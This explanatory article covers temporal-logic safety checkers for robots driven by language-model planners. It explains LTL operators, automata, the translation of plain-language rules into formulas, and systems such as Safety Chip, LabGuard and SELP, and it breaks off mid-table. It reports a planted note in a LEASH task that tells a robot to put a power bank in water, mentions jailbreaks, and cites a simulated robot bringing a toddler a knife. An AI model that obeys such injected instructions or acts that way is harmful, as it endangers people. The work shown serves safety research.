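# Temporal-logic and rule constraints on robots controlled by language models

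## How language models control robots, and what temporal logic can say about them

Since about 2022, roboticists have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what a robot should do next. The model reads an instruction in ordinary language and picks actions from a list of the robot's existing skills, such as "go to the kitchen" or "pour". A model used this way is called a language-model planner, and its choices can be dangerous. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six leading models on tabletop tasks that contained a hazard, some in simulation and some on a real robot arm. The share of runs that caused or risked harm ranged from 9 to 77 per cent.

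One remedy is to write rules in a formal language and have a separate program, the checker, test the robot's plans or actions against them. Many household rules concern order and time. For example, the stove must be off before the robot leaves, and the robot should not hand anyone a hot pan until it has cooled. Temporal logic can express such rules exactly. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

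### The control loop

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's Astra model as the planner for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and the system turned its camera images and laser scans into a three-dimensional reconstruction with stored views. This reconstruction is the robot's world model, its record of places and objects, including those out of sight. A person then asked the robot to fetch some forgotten medicine, which was in a drawer. The planner located the drawer from the stored views and called skills one after another: navigate, open the drawer, pick from the drawer. After each skill, it received the outcome and could revise its next choice.

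In each turn of this loop in *HumanCLAW* (2026), the model receives the instruction, the current camera image and a short text history of past decisions and their results. It outputs one skill from a fixed set, with a numerical setting for that skill. A separate motion generator turns this output into movement, and a new image starts the next turn.

Controllers below the planner move the robot, largely because language models are slow. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimated that steering a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while language models could deliver one every two and a half to five seconds. No model they tested got a fallen G1 to stand up. Models did much better when they gave high-level commands to a pretrained controller. Since September 2026 researchers have also let Astra steer robot arms directly, but Zhu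 and colleagues cite an NVIDIA report that put its delay per call at about 285 times that of a specialised control model. The skill list also helps with safety, because a checker can reason far more easily about a named action with a known effect than about a stream of joint angles.

### Where a checker can sit

A task can first be checked before any plan exists. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe a gate that examines the instruction together with a description of the scene and the user. It authorises the task, rejects it, or defers to a person when something important is unknown. A check this early can't allow for everything that happens later. In one *LEASH* task, for example, the robot has to put a dumbbell into a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket during the lift.

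A check before each action can use the current state of the scene. Zhu and colleagues include such a check, and another inside long skills, just before operations such as opening the gripper or pouring. However, a step-by-step checker may allow three harmless steps and block the fourth, by which time a pan is already on the flame. Obi and colleagues therefore verify the plan before execution and also monitor the robot while it acts.

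At the lowest level of the control loop, a checker can correct the motor command itself. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes control barrier functions, mathematical conditions used to keep the robot within a safe set of states while changing each command as little as possible. They handle distances and speeds well but don't account for what the objects are, so a robot can avoid every collision and still put a phone in a bowl of water.

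Some checkers use a learned model instead of logic. In *LEASH*, a fast model scores each proposal for safety under a written policy, and the gate allows any proposal that scores above a threshold. Such a model can recognise hazards for which nobody wrote a formula, but it can also misjudge them, and there is no proof that its answers are correct. A temporal-logic checker always gives the same result for the same history, and an engineer can work out that result in advance. However, as Obi and colleagues object, it catches only what the engineer thought to check for.

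### Propositions, traces and operators

The smallest unit of the logic is the atomic proposition, a true-or-false statement about the robot or the scene at one moment, such as "the oven is on". A trace lists which propositions are true at each moment. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that leaves its charger in a lab and drives to the kitchen, staying within wifi range. Its trace begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi} and omits the robot's speed and exact path.

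Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) combine these propositions using the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), along with a few temporal operators.

| Operator | Household sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always (G) | Never put the phone in water. | G ¬phone-in-water |
| Eventually (F) | Water the plants at some point. | F plants-watered |
| Next (X) | Whenever the fridge is open, shut it in the next step. | G (fridge-open → X ¬fridge-open) |
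| Until (U) | Keep the tap running until the bucket is full. | tap-on U bucket-full |
| Weak until (W) | Don't pick up the book before the coffee machine is on. | ¬book-held W coffee-on |

The formula p U q ("p until q") holds at a given moment if q is true then or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment from the given moment until then. "Eventually q" is shorthand for "true until q", and "always p", written G p, means that ¬p is never true. Weak until, written p W q, does not require q to become true if p always holds, and is defined as (p U q) ∨ G p.

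The difference matters for prohibitions. The coffee-machine rule comes from *Plug in the Safety Chip* by Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), who gave it to a Spot robot. They wrote it with weak until, so a robot that never touches the book doesn't have to switch on the coffee machine. The same paper writes "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with ordinary until. Read literally, that formula requires the robot to put the fish in the fridge even if it never picks up the pie.

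The order of the symbols matters just as much. Tumova and colleagues describe a rule that a robot should avoid an epoxy floor, but they print it as ¬G epoxy, "it is not the case that the robot is always on the epoxy". A robot satisfies that formula if it is off the epoxy even once. The rule they describe is G ¬epoxy, "the robot is always off the epoxy".

The meaning of "next" depends on what counts as a moment. In the tutorial's main definition, the trace advances only when some proposition changes, so "after the kitchen, next the meeting room" is a sensible instruction. If the system instead records a moment every second, a robot that spends two seconds in the kitchen violates the same formula.

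### Safety rules and obligations

A rule is a safety rule if every violation can be detected from a finite stretch of behaviour. Once the phone is in the water, for example, nothing the robot does afterwards can make the trace satisfy the rule. The weak-until rule about the book is also a safety rule. So is another of the Spot robot's rules, that it may visit the hallway at most three times, which is violated on the fourth visit.

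"If the stove is on, it must later be off" is an obligation, written G (stove-on → F ¬stove-on). However long the stove has been on, it may still go off later, so no finite run can prove that the robot has broken the rule. This means it isn't a safety rule, even though it starts with G. The tap rule, which uses the ordinary until, combines a safety rule with an obligation. The robot clearly breaks it if the tap stops before the bucket is full, but if the bucket leaks and the tap runs forever, there is no moment at which the rule fails.

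A checker can enforce a safety rule by refusing an action. Refusal alone can't enforce the stove rule, because a robot that does nothing leaves the stove on. Adding a deadline, such as "off within ten minutes", makes it a safety rule, because a violation can be detected as soon as the ten minutes have passed. Plain LTL measures time in steps rather than minutes, but signal temporal logic, a related logic for measured quantities and real time, can express the deadline in minutes.

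### From a formula to an automaton

A checker needs to store only the information about the past that affects what the rule still requires. An automaton can store this in a finite set of states, with a transition for each possible next moment. Each state can be understood as the formula that remains to be satisfied, found by rewriting the rule after every moment. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses this rewriting, known as progression, directly to monitor language models, partly because people can read the remaining formula and partly because a new rule can be added without building a new automaton. It is more common to build the automaton in advance.

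Yang and colleagues use the example rule "do not enter the bathroom before the living room". If B means "the robot is in the bathroom" and L means "the robot is in the living room", the formula is ¬B W L. It holds now if L is true now, or if B is false now and the formula holds from the next moment on. The machine's three states correspond to what remains to be satisfied. If the robot is in the living room, nothing remains. If it is in the bathroom, the rule has been permanently violated. If it is anywhere else, the same formula remains.

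| Current state | Robot in living room | Robot in bathroom | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Released | Broken | Waiting |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Waiting and Released are accepting states, so a trace may end in either one without breaking the rule. With ordinary until, the table would be the same, but Waiting would not be accepting, because the robot would still have to visit the living room.

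Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, which leaves the machine in Waiting, and has to go to the toilet.

- **First sequence: "walk to bathroom".** At the predicted next moment B is true and L is false, so the machine would pass from Waiting to Broken. The checker works this out before the robot moves and refuses the action.
- **Second sequence: "walk to living room", "walk to bathroom".** The first action takes the machine from Waiting to Released. The second leaves it in Released, and the checker allows both.

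In Yang and colleagues' version, a second rule required the robot to visit the bedroom before the living room. After two refusals, each with an explanation, the planner's final route was bedroom, living room, bathroom and toilet.

The machine never leaves Released, so for the rest of the day the robot may go straight from the kitchen to the bathroom any number of times. Someone who wanted every bathroom visit to pass through the living room has written the wrong rule, and the checker will enforce it as written. The verdict also depends on how finely the system records the trace. If the way to the living room leads through the bathroom, a trace recorded only at the end of each skill will not show the breach, so Yang and colleagues also track the propositions between actions.

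The construction works for every LTL formula. In general it gives a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice.

### Plans that end

The original LTL describes traces that go on forever, but a robot's plan ends. This matters a good deal for rules that use "eventually", though hardly at all for the bathroom rule. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of work on specifying and enforcing safety rules, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) judge plans by a finite-trace version of the logic, in which "eventually" means before the plan ends. This changes what some formulas require. The patrol rule GF kitchen, "visit the kitchen again and again", requires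 only that the robot be in the kitchen at the last moment. The stove rule requires only that the stove be off at the end, which is probably what the householder wanted, though it allows the stove to burn unattended for an hour before that.

While the robot is still working, an unmet "eventually" is neither satisfied nor broken. Treating it as broken would prevent the robot from ever turning the stove on, and treating it as satisfied would let the robot finish with the stove burning. Yang and colleagues require that, during the task, the automaton be in a state from which it can still reach an accepting state. When the planner declares the task finished, the automaton must be in an accepting state. In one run, the planner had a book delivered to a shelf and declared the task finished. The checker rejected this because two rules required a robot that had shelved the book to later visit the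 television and put the mail on the office table. The planner added both steps and tried again, but the checker rejected the second attempt because the robot had passed through the hallway and therefore also had to visit a statue.

Even if the automaton has a path to an accepting state, the robot may be unable to follow it. For example, the statue may be behind a locked door, or the battery may run out while the stove is still on.

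### What a correct formula leaves open

Older work in robotics handled locked doors by including them in the model. In Tumova and colleagues' approach, a program combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves, then searches the result for a path that satisfies the formula. The plan is therefore correct by construction, provided the map is right. A language-model planner produces a plan without that guarantee, and the plan is then checked against the formula. Some recent systems fall between these two approaches. For example, *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses the current state of the automaton to rank a robot's candidate movements by their progress towards an accepting state.

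Even with a correct formula, the robot and its surroundings make checking difficult. Some actions cannot be undone. In an article by Scheffler for the University of Pennsylvania's news site, the engineer Vijay Kumar points to actions with "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects". A monitor that reports Broken as the glass leaves the gripper has correctly detected the violation, but too late to prevent it. The checker has to refuse earlier, while the robot can still continue safely. Shields apply this idea. They are checkers that engineers compute in advance so that the robot always has a permitted action.

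Wrong perception is a separate problem, because the trace records the room as the system perceives it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that recent Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they read about everyday situations as text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their environment, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experiments were designed to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home. A formula that forbids taking knives to children would not stop a robot whose system had marked "a child is present" as false.

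Finally, the planner may make a mistake, or someone may turn it against its user with a jailbreak, an input that makes a language model do what its safety training was meant to prevent. Text in the room can also contain instructions. In one *LEASH* task, a note contains an instruction for the robot to put a power bank in water. The note can't change the transitions of an automaton outside the planner, which is the main reason for keeping the checker separate. The checker protects only against actions that some rule forbids, and this protection fails if the attacker can also change the rules or the propositions that the checker receives.

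## Turning a safety rule in plain language into a formula

People write safety rules in ordinary sentences, but a checker needs formulas. Someone who knows temporal logic can translate each rule by hand, but few people who run a home or laboratory know it, so researchers have used language models to translate the rules. If a formula means something different from the original sentence, the checker's output won't reveal the error.

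### From phrases to propositions

In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented Lang2LTL, a system that translates navigation commands into temporal-logic formulas in four steps. One such command was "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank".

1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
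2. The system matches each phrase to an entry in its map. It converts the phrase and the description of every entry into lists of numbers, made so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and takes the closest entry. The store becomes "walmart" and the bank becomes "chase".
3. Letters replace the phrases, which gives "Go to A, but only after visiting B". A smaller language model trained on such sentences translates the pattern into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
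4. The system puts the names back: F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase).

Because letters replace the names, the model in the third step has to learn only sentence patterns, and it can learn them from sentences about any setting. Liu and colleagues tested the system on maps of 21 cities that were new to it. Finding the phrases and matching them to the map each succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. The whole system got 81.8 per cent of commands right, so most of the errors came from the third step. Accuracy was lower on patterns missing from the training data. It was 49 per cent on a set of commands that other researchers had collected from the public.

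The matching step can also choose the wrong object. If the map contains two Starbucks cafés, Lang2LTL picks one at random. It matches every phrase to the closest entry, even when the map doesn't contain the object the phrase refers to. In a house whose map has no bleach, a rule about bleach might be applied to fabric softener instead.

*NL2TL* (2023) also translated sentences with placeholders. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) points out that it did not link them to a particular robot's surroundings, so it covers only Lang2LTL's third step. Placeholders are still in use, but large general-purpose models have mostly replaced small models trained for the purpose. In a later comparison on 182 delivery instructions, Lang2LTL reached 83 per cent accuracy with new examples to imitate and 54 per cent with its original ones. GPT-4o reached 87 per cent by building each formula step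 by step from its own most frequent answers.

### The pie and the fish

A householder might give a robot a rule much like one of the Spot robot's: "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the freezer." The phrases give two propositions, pie-held and fish-in-freezer. There are two candidate formulas:

- With until: ¬pie-held U fish-in-freezer
- With weak until: ¬pie-held W fish-in-freezer

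Four complete runs show how they differ.

| What the robot does | Until | Weak until |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes the fish, then picks up the pie | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Picks up the pie, then freezes the fish | Broken | Broken |
| Freezes the fish and never touches the pie | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Washes the dishes and touches neither | Broken | Satisfied |

The last run shows that only the until formula requires the robot to freeze the fish at some point. A checker using that formula would not let the planner finish after the dishes, so the planner would probably freeze a fish that someone had left out to thaw for dinner.

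The mistake is easy to make because it does no harm in commands like the one about the store. There, F A already requires the robot to visit the store, and it may not do that before visiting the bank, so it must visit the bank whichever operator the formula uses. A prohibition has no F A, so a translator that has learned "only after" and "before" from navigation commands can turn it into a formula that requires the robot to carry out a task.

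### Common translation errors

| Error | Sentence | Correct formula | Faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed polarity | Keep the window shut while the heater is on. | G (heater-on → ¬window-open) | G (heater-on → window-open) |
| Wrong scope | Go to the monument, take a picture and stay there. | F (monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument) | F (monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument |
| Missing "always" | If the iron is on, someone must be in the room. | G (iron-on → person-in-room) | iron-on → person-in-room |
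| Missing condition | Hand scissors only to adults, and only when closed. | G (hand-scissors → adult ∧ closed) | G (hand-scissors → adult) |
| Ban on a whole skill | Don't pour water on burning oil. | G ¬(pour-water ∧ oil-burning) | G ¬pour-water |

The monument example comes from *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where misplaced parentheses caused most of the models' mistakes. In the faulty version, "always at the monument" is outside "eventually", so the robot must be at the monument from the start. Lang2LTL avoided parentheses by writing each operator before the things it applies to.

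Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. If a rule forbids the robot from ever pouring water, the owner will find out when the robot refuses to water the plants. The faulty iron rule is harder to notice because it applies only to the first moment. If the iron is off when the robot starts work, the formula is already satisfied, and the checker will never refuse anything because of it.

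Software can automatically test whether a formula is well formed, whether at least one trace satisfies it, and whether at least one trace breaks it. These tests find contradictions and rules that forbid nothing, but every faulty formula in the table passes all three. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator by rewarding it for formulas that pass. They used more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including robotics and aerospace. In their tests, 86 per cent of the formulas passed, but only 28 per cent meant the same as the reference translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for Mistral-7B, a small model that can run on a local computer. Grammar constraints and relevant examples raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10 to 93 per cent, and the share with the right meaning from 7 to about 40 per cent.

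### How well the larger models do

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 1,475 formulas. They generated most of these at random, turned them into stiff English using fixed grammatical rules, and had three language models rephrase the results. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 67 per cent. Accuracy fell as formulas grew longer and their temporal operators became more deeply nested.

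Some of these formulas nest temporal operators nine deep, which is deeper than any sensible household rule would go, so the average probably understates how well the models would handle "never put the phone in water". But Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 76 per cent on the simpler patterns of an older benchmark, VLTL, where earlier work had reported 95 to 100 per cent.

Some of the translation errors came from faulty English sentences. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the rephrased sentences that no model had translated correctly and fixed those that needed it, which amounted to 29 per cent of all the rephrased sentences. These corrections raised the average score by about ten points. They did not review the other rephrased sentences, so some of those may also be faulty.

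Models have also struggled with other formal languages. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. They call specification the bottleneck for the whole field. The systems' scores aren't comparable because the tests use such different sentences, but none of the scores justifies using a translated safety rule without checking it.

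### Approval by an expert

One remedy is to have an expert in temporal logic approve each formula, and *Plug in the Safety Chip* tested its checker with and without this step. The review adds little work if the rules are few and stay in use for months. Its protection depends on how well experts read formulas.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying mistakes in LTL after hearing a roboticist introduce it with an error that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022). They surveyed three classes of students at a US university and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. When asked to write a formula for an English sentence, the researchers got 28 per cent of their answers wrong, and the students in the last two classes got 47 per cent wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always", as in the faulty iron rule.

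Participants were better at reading formulas than writing them, which is encouraging because an approver mostly reads. The researchers misexplained 15 per cent of the formulas and the students about 24 per cent. But half of one class and two of the researchers read "until" as "weak until". Anyone who makes this mistake would approve the "until" version of the pie rule without seeing that it requires the robot to freeze the fish.

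*Little Tricky Logic* itself contains a mistake of this kind. It describes G red U ¬red as unsatisfiable, but any trace in which the red light is off at the first moment satisfies the formula, because the right-hand side is already true and the left-hand side never has to hold.

The participants answered abstract questions, mostly about coloured lights, without the software that experts normally use to test a formula, so their error rates may be lower in practice. However, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), a separate study that also included people with no training in formal methods, concluded that such specifications are not inherently readable and that experts overestimate how readable they are. An expert's approval is useful, but it does not guarantee that the formula is correct.

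### Translating the formula back

Users who can't read the formula can read an English version instead. In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed rules turn each operator into words, so G p becomes "always p holds" and p U q becomes "p holds until q holds". The user confirms this text before the system builds a controller. A language model adds an explanation, but the user bases their approval on the rule-generated text, which is certain to follow the formula's structure.

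*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model explain each formula it produces. These explanations are easier to read than text generated by fixed rules, but they are not guaranteed to describe the formula accurately. If the model mistranslates a sentence, it may well describe the formula as though it matched the sentence.

Back-translation takes the user about a minute per rule. It works well for reversed polarity, since "whenever the heater is on, the window is open" is plainly wrong. Most people would miss the error in the pie example, however, because the until formula translates to something like "the pie is not held until the fish is in the freezer", which sounds just like the original rule. Quansah and Bonnah's system uses an intermediate language with separate phrases, "until" and "weakly until", which removes the ambiguity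 only for readers who already know the difference.

Examples of behaviour may help more than better wording. Greenman and colleagues suspected that some of their participants' misreadings would have disappeared if the questions had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it. A translation system could similarly show the householder a run in which the robot washes the dishes, leaves the pie and the fish alone, and still breaks the rule, which the householder could object to without knowing any logic.

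### A statistical guarantee

Another option is to generate several translations and keep the meaning that most of them share, as the planning system SELP does. This removes occasional errors, but if the model misreads a sentence the same way nearly every time, the majority translation will be wrong. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore use instructions with known correct formulas to measure how much agreement is enough.

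Their system builds a formula one symbol at a time, asking GPT-4o ten times at each step which operator or proposition should come next. Their worked example uses five answers. The instruction is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", and the formula so far is "F (". In two answers the robot picks up the red box, in one the red package, and in one the green bottle. The fifth answer is malformed. The system discards it and merges "package" with "box" because their meanings are close. The red box now has three quarters of the remaining answers and the green bottle has one quarter.

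The system sets a threshold, the smallest share an answer needs, using 200 instructions with known formulas. For each one, it records the lowest share that the correct symbol received at any step from either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek v3. If the user wants 95 per cent of translations to be correct, the system sets the threshold so that at least 191 of the 200 recorded shares reach it. With a threshold of 0.3, only the red box would qualify, and the system would add it to the formula. With a threshold of 0.2, the green bottle would qualify too, so the system would check DeepSeek's shares and keep only the symbols that qualify with both models. If more than one remained, it would ask a person to choose, and if none did, it would abandon the translation.

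This method is called conformal prediction. If a new instruction comes from the same source as the 200, its own lowest share is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. In general, for an error rate α chosen by the user,

P(the formula means the same as the instruction) ≥ 1 − α.

In tests with targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent, the system got 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 per cent of formulas right. Such small shortfalls are expected with samples of this size. People had to help with at most 4 per cent of the formulas, compared with at least 30 per cent without the second model.

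The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that new instructions resemble those used for calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues also calibrated the system on delivery tasks, then gave it instructions about communication, exploration and talking to people. At the same three targets, accuracy fell to 79.5, 80.5 and 84.5 per cent. The system asked for help with only 3.5 to 6 per cent of these formulas, so a user would have had little warning of the errors. A household would need its own collection of safety rules paired with correct formulas, which someone would have to write by hand.

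The person who helps must also choose the right symbol whenever it is offered. Many of Greenman and colleagues' participants would have struggled to choose between temporal operators. A choice counts as correct only if it matches how the people who prepared the 200 examples understood them. For example, one test instruction tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" something. The delivery could begin before the robot reaches the street or only afterwards, and the researchers had to pick one reading and count the other as wrong.

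Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers the rules as a collection, not any particular rule. At the 95 per cent level, up to two rules could be wrong on average in a home with 40, with no indication of which ones.

### Filling in a form instead

A translator has less room for error if it fills in a form instead of writing a free formula. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, took this approach to chemistry laboratories, where safety rules already exist in manuals and on hazard labels. Their form has six typed fields, meaning that each field accepts only a particular kind of entry. This is how it looks for a rule that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach:

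| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The receiving container holds nothing incompatible |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A program turns the completed form into a monitor. Whenever the robot proposes one of the listed actions, the monitor checks the condition against the recorded contents of the containers, then allows, changes or blocks the action. Since the form separates the actions from the condition, a translator is less likely to turn a rule about one mixture into a ban on pouring. However, the form has only 15 types of constraint, and a rule that fits none of them can't be entered.

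Yang, Ji and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, chemical reference works and experts. Rewording these gave 812 examples, and five annotators reviewed every rule and every rewording. They used the examples to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the translator, and added hand-written rules for recognising the names of substances. To test the translator on unfamiliar writing, they trained it on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each source.

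It identified which actions a rule covers fairly well, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and extra actions. It did poorly on the condition, matching the annotators' version exactly in only 23.1 per cent of cases. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two conditions can differ in form and mean the same thing.

*LabGuard* reports in its abstract that the system "reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%" in simulation. The first figure is for Qwen3-8B before any training on the rules, and the second is for the finished translator. The monitors were running in both cases, and the table of results has no row for a robot without them, so the improvement shows the value of better translation, not of monitoring itself. Simple pattern matching, at 34.2%, did better than the untrained translator. In these simulated runs the safety layer also appears to have logged the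 unsafe events itself, so the count may omit any that it failed to recognise.

A separate test of 100 scripted scenarios compared monitors with no monitors. Of the 70 dangerous scenarios, 7 counted as caught with no safety layer, 41 with the finished translator, and 54 with forms that annotators had filled in correctly. So 13 of the translator's 29 misses came from translation. The other 16 dangers, such as a reaction that gives off heat, needed kinds of check that LabGuard didn't have, so no translation of the rules could have caught them.

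## Checking each action against approved rules

Once people have approved the formulas, a checker can follow the robot step by step and test each action before the robot takes it. Safety Chip, which Yang and colleagues built at Brown University in 2023, works this way, and it is the source of the earlier sections' rules about the bathroom, the pie and the coffee machine. Yang and colleagues had experts approve each formula partly with industrial robots in mind, because safety standards such as ISO 61508 call for behaviour that engineers can verify, but they did not try to meet ISO 61508 itself.

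### How Safety Chip works

Before the task starts, Safety Chip joins all the approved formulas with "and" and builds one automaton from the result. It then repeats these steps:

1. The planner proposes one action from its list of skills, such as "walk to bedside table".
2. The checker works out how the action would change the propositions, both along the way and at the end.
3. It traces these changes through the automaton.
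4. If the automaton would enter a state from which it can no longer reach an accepting state, the checker refuses the action. Otherwise the robot carries it out.
5. After a refusal, a language model receives the rules in English, the actions so far and the changes that caused the breach, and writes a short explanation.
6. The system adds the explanation to the planner's prompt, and the planner proposes another action.

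The planner ends the task by proposing "DONE", which the checker accepts only if the automaton is in an accepting state.

Without the explanation, the planner would probably propose the same action again, because its prompt would not have changed. A language model writes the explanation, so it may be wrong. A wrong explanation can waste time or cause the task to fail, but it can't let a forbidden action through, because the automaton has already determined whether the action is allowed.

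The second step mattered in the book-delivery run described earlier, in which ten rules applied. The checker rejected the planner's first action, walking to the bedside table where the book was, because a rule required the robot to visit the bookshelf first. When the robot later made that walk, it passed a lamp and the hallway, which triggered rules that required it to visit the television and the statue. The action's name mentions none of these places. The planner's example for this task had five actions before "DONE", and the finished run had 17.

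The robot's route isn't always known when its action is checked. In that case, *GARV* (2026) checks every route that the map and the description of the action allow. It returns either a certificate that all of them are safe or an example of a route that breaks a rule. If the system can set the route, *GARV* also looks for the most efficient safe one that keeps the planner's sequence of actions.

### Trials in simulation and on a robot

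Yang and colleagues first tested Safety Chip in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. They used 20 tasks, such as putting salmon in the fridge, and applied between one and five rules to each. In one set of trials, the rules covered only visits to four rooms, while in the other they also covered objects, such as requiring the robot to close the fridge after opening it. The prompt included a correct sequence of actions for each task under a slightly different title, so the main difficulty was obeying the rules.

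| | Rooms: tasks completed | Rooms: runs without a breach | Objects: tasks completed | Objects: runs without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not approved | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas approved by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

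The 100 per cent safety rates follow almost directly from the design. The simulator supplied the checker with a list of which propositions were true, and a run counted as unsafe if it entered a state that the automaton forbids, which the checker prevents. These trials therefore can't show how Safety Chip would perform with a camera that sometimes misses objects. The 98 per cent completion rate is more informative, because it means the planner nearly always found another way to do the task after the checker rejected an action.

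Rewording the rules made little difference to a planner that had them in its prompt, so ambiguous English was not the main reason it broke them. When the robot used formulas that nobody had approved, it broke more rules and failed more tasks, since a wrong formula can forbid an action the task needs. One example in the translation prompt may have contributed to these errors. It wrongly turns "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" into a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B.

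The team then gave a Spot robot two tasks in a room with 23 objects and landmarks, imposed up to ten rules, and ran each task twice. With Safety Chip, the robot completed 98 per cent of runs and broke no rules. With the rules only in the prompt, it also completed 98 per cent, but only 34 per cent of runs were safe, and none were safe with more than five rules. A third system, Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a program for the whole task, completed 53 per cent of runs and was safe in 55 per cent. The team assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, and two tasks are a small sample.

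Yang and colleagues also ran three tests in which the rules contradicted the task. The two systems without a checker attempted the task anyway and broke the rules. Safety Chip's robot abandoned the task without breaking any rules, which is the right outcome when no permitted plan exists.

### Newer planners

All of these trials used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and newer models are much better at following written rules. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) put temporal-logic rules in the prompt for 91 long VirtualHome tasks. About 90 per cent of GPT-5.5's plans and 92 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's were safe. When the team ran the models' actions in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more physical detail, 67 per cent of GPT-5.5's runs and 55 per cent of Claude's were safe. The tasks in the two simulators differed, but Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to details below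 the level of the plan, such as the coordinates a model sends the robot to.

Extra rules can also make planning harder. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence rules to standard planning puzzles. One rule required moving the yellow block immediately after moving the red block. Such rules roughly halved performance across four reasoning models. Safety Chip keeps the rules out of the planner's prompt until a refusal, so the planner has fewer of them to handle at once.

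Newer models may do better still, and some researchers train planners specifically to obey rules. *SLoSa* (2026), for example, aims to efficiently train compact models whose plans satisfy formal constraints. A better planner triggers fewer refusals, which reduces the overhead of checking, but the checker is still needed to catch the remaining breaches.

### Removing forbidden actions from the planner's choices

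A checker can also act earlier, while the planner is still choosing its next word. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with a vote among translations of each command into logical formulas. A language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases of the command, and a model trained for translation turns each of these into ten formulas. A program then groups the 200 formulas by logical meaning and keeps the largest group, without a person approving the result. Voting raised accuracy from 88.4 to 98.0 per cent on commands for a drone, and from 87.4 to 95.2 per cent on commands for a robot arm.

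The second stage relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose the rule is not to visit landmark A before landmark B, and the planner has just written "Goto". It gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, with the rest spread over other places. Going to A would put the automaton in a state with no path to an accepting state, so SELP sets that probability to zero. It divides the others by 0.25 so that they add up to one again:

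| Next place | Original probability | After removing A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The planner then chooses again until it picks a permitted action. This method, constrained decoding, rules out forbidden actions without explaining to the planner why they were rejected, but it requires control over how the model selects its words. Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 2, on tens of thousands of plans that satisfied the rules and took little time to carry out.

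The SELP tests covered 500 tasks for a drone in a 12-room building and 500 for an arm moving coloured blocks into boxes, each with one to five rules. A plan counted as safe only if it also completed the task, so the figures are not comparable with Yang and colleagues' safety rates.

| System | Drone: safe plans | Drone: planning time | Arm: safe plans | Arm: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
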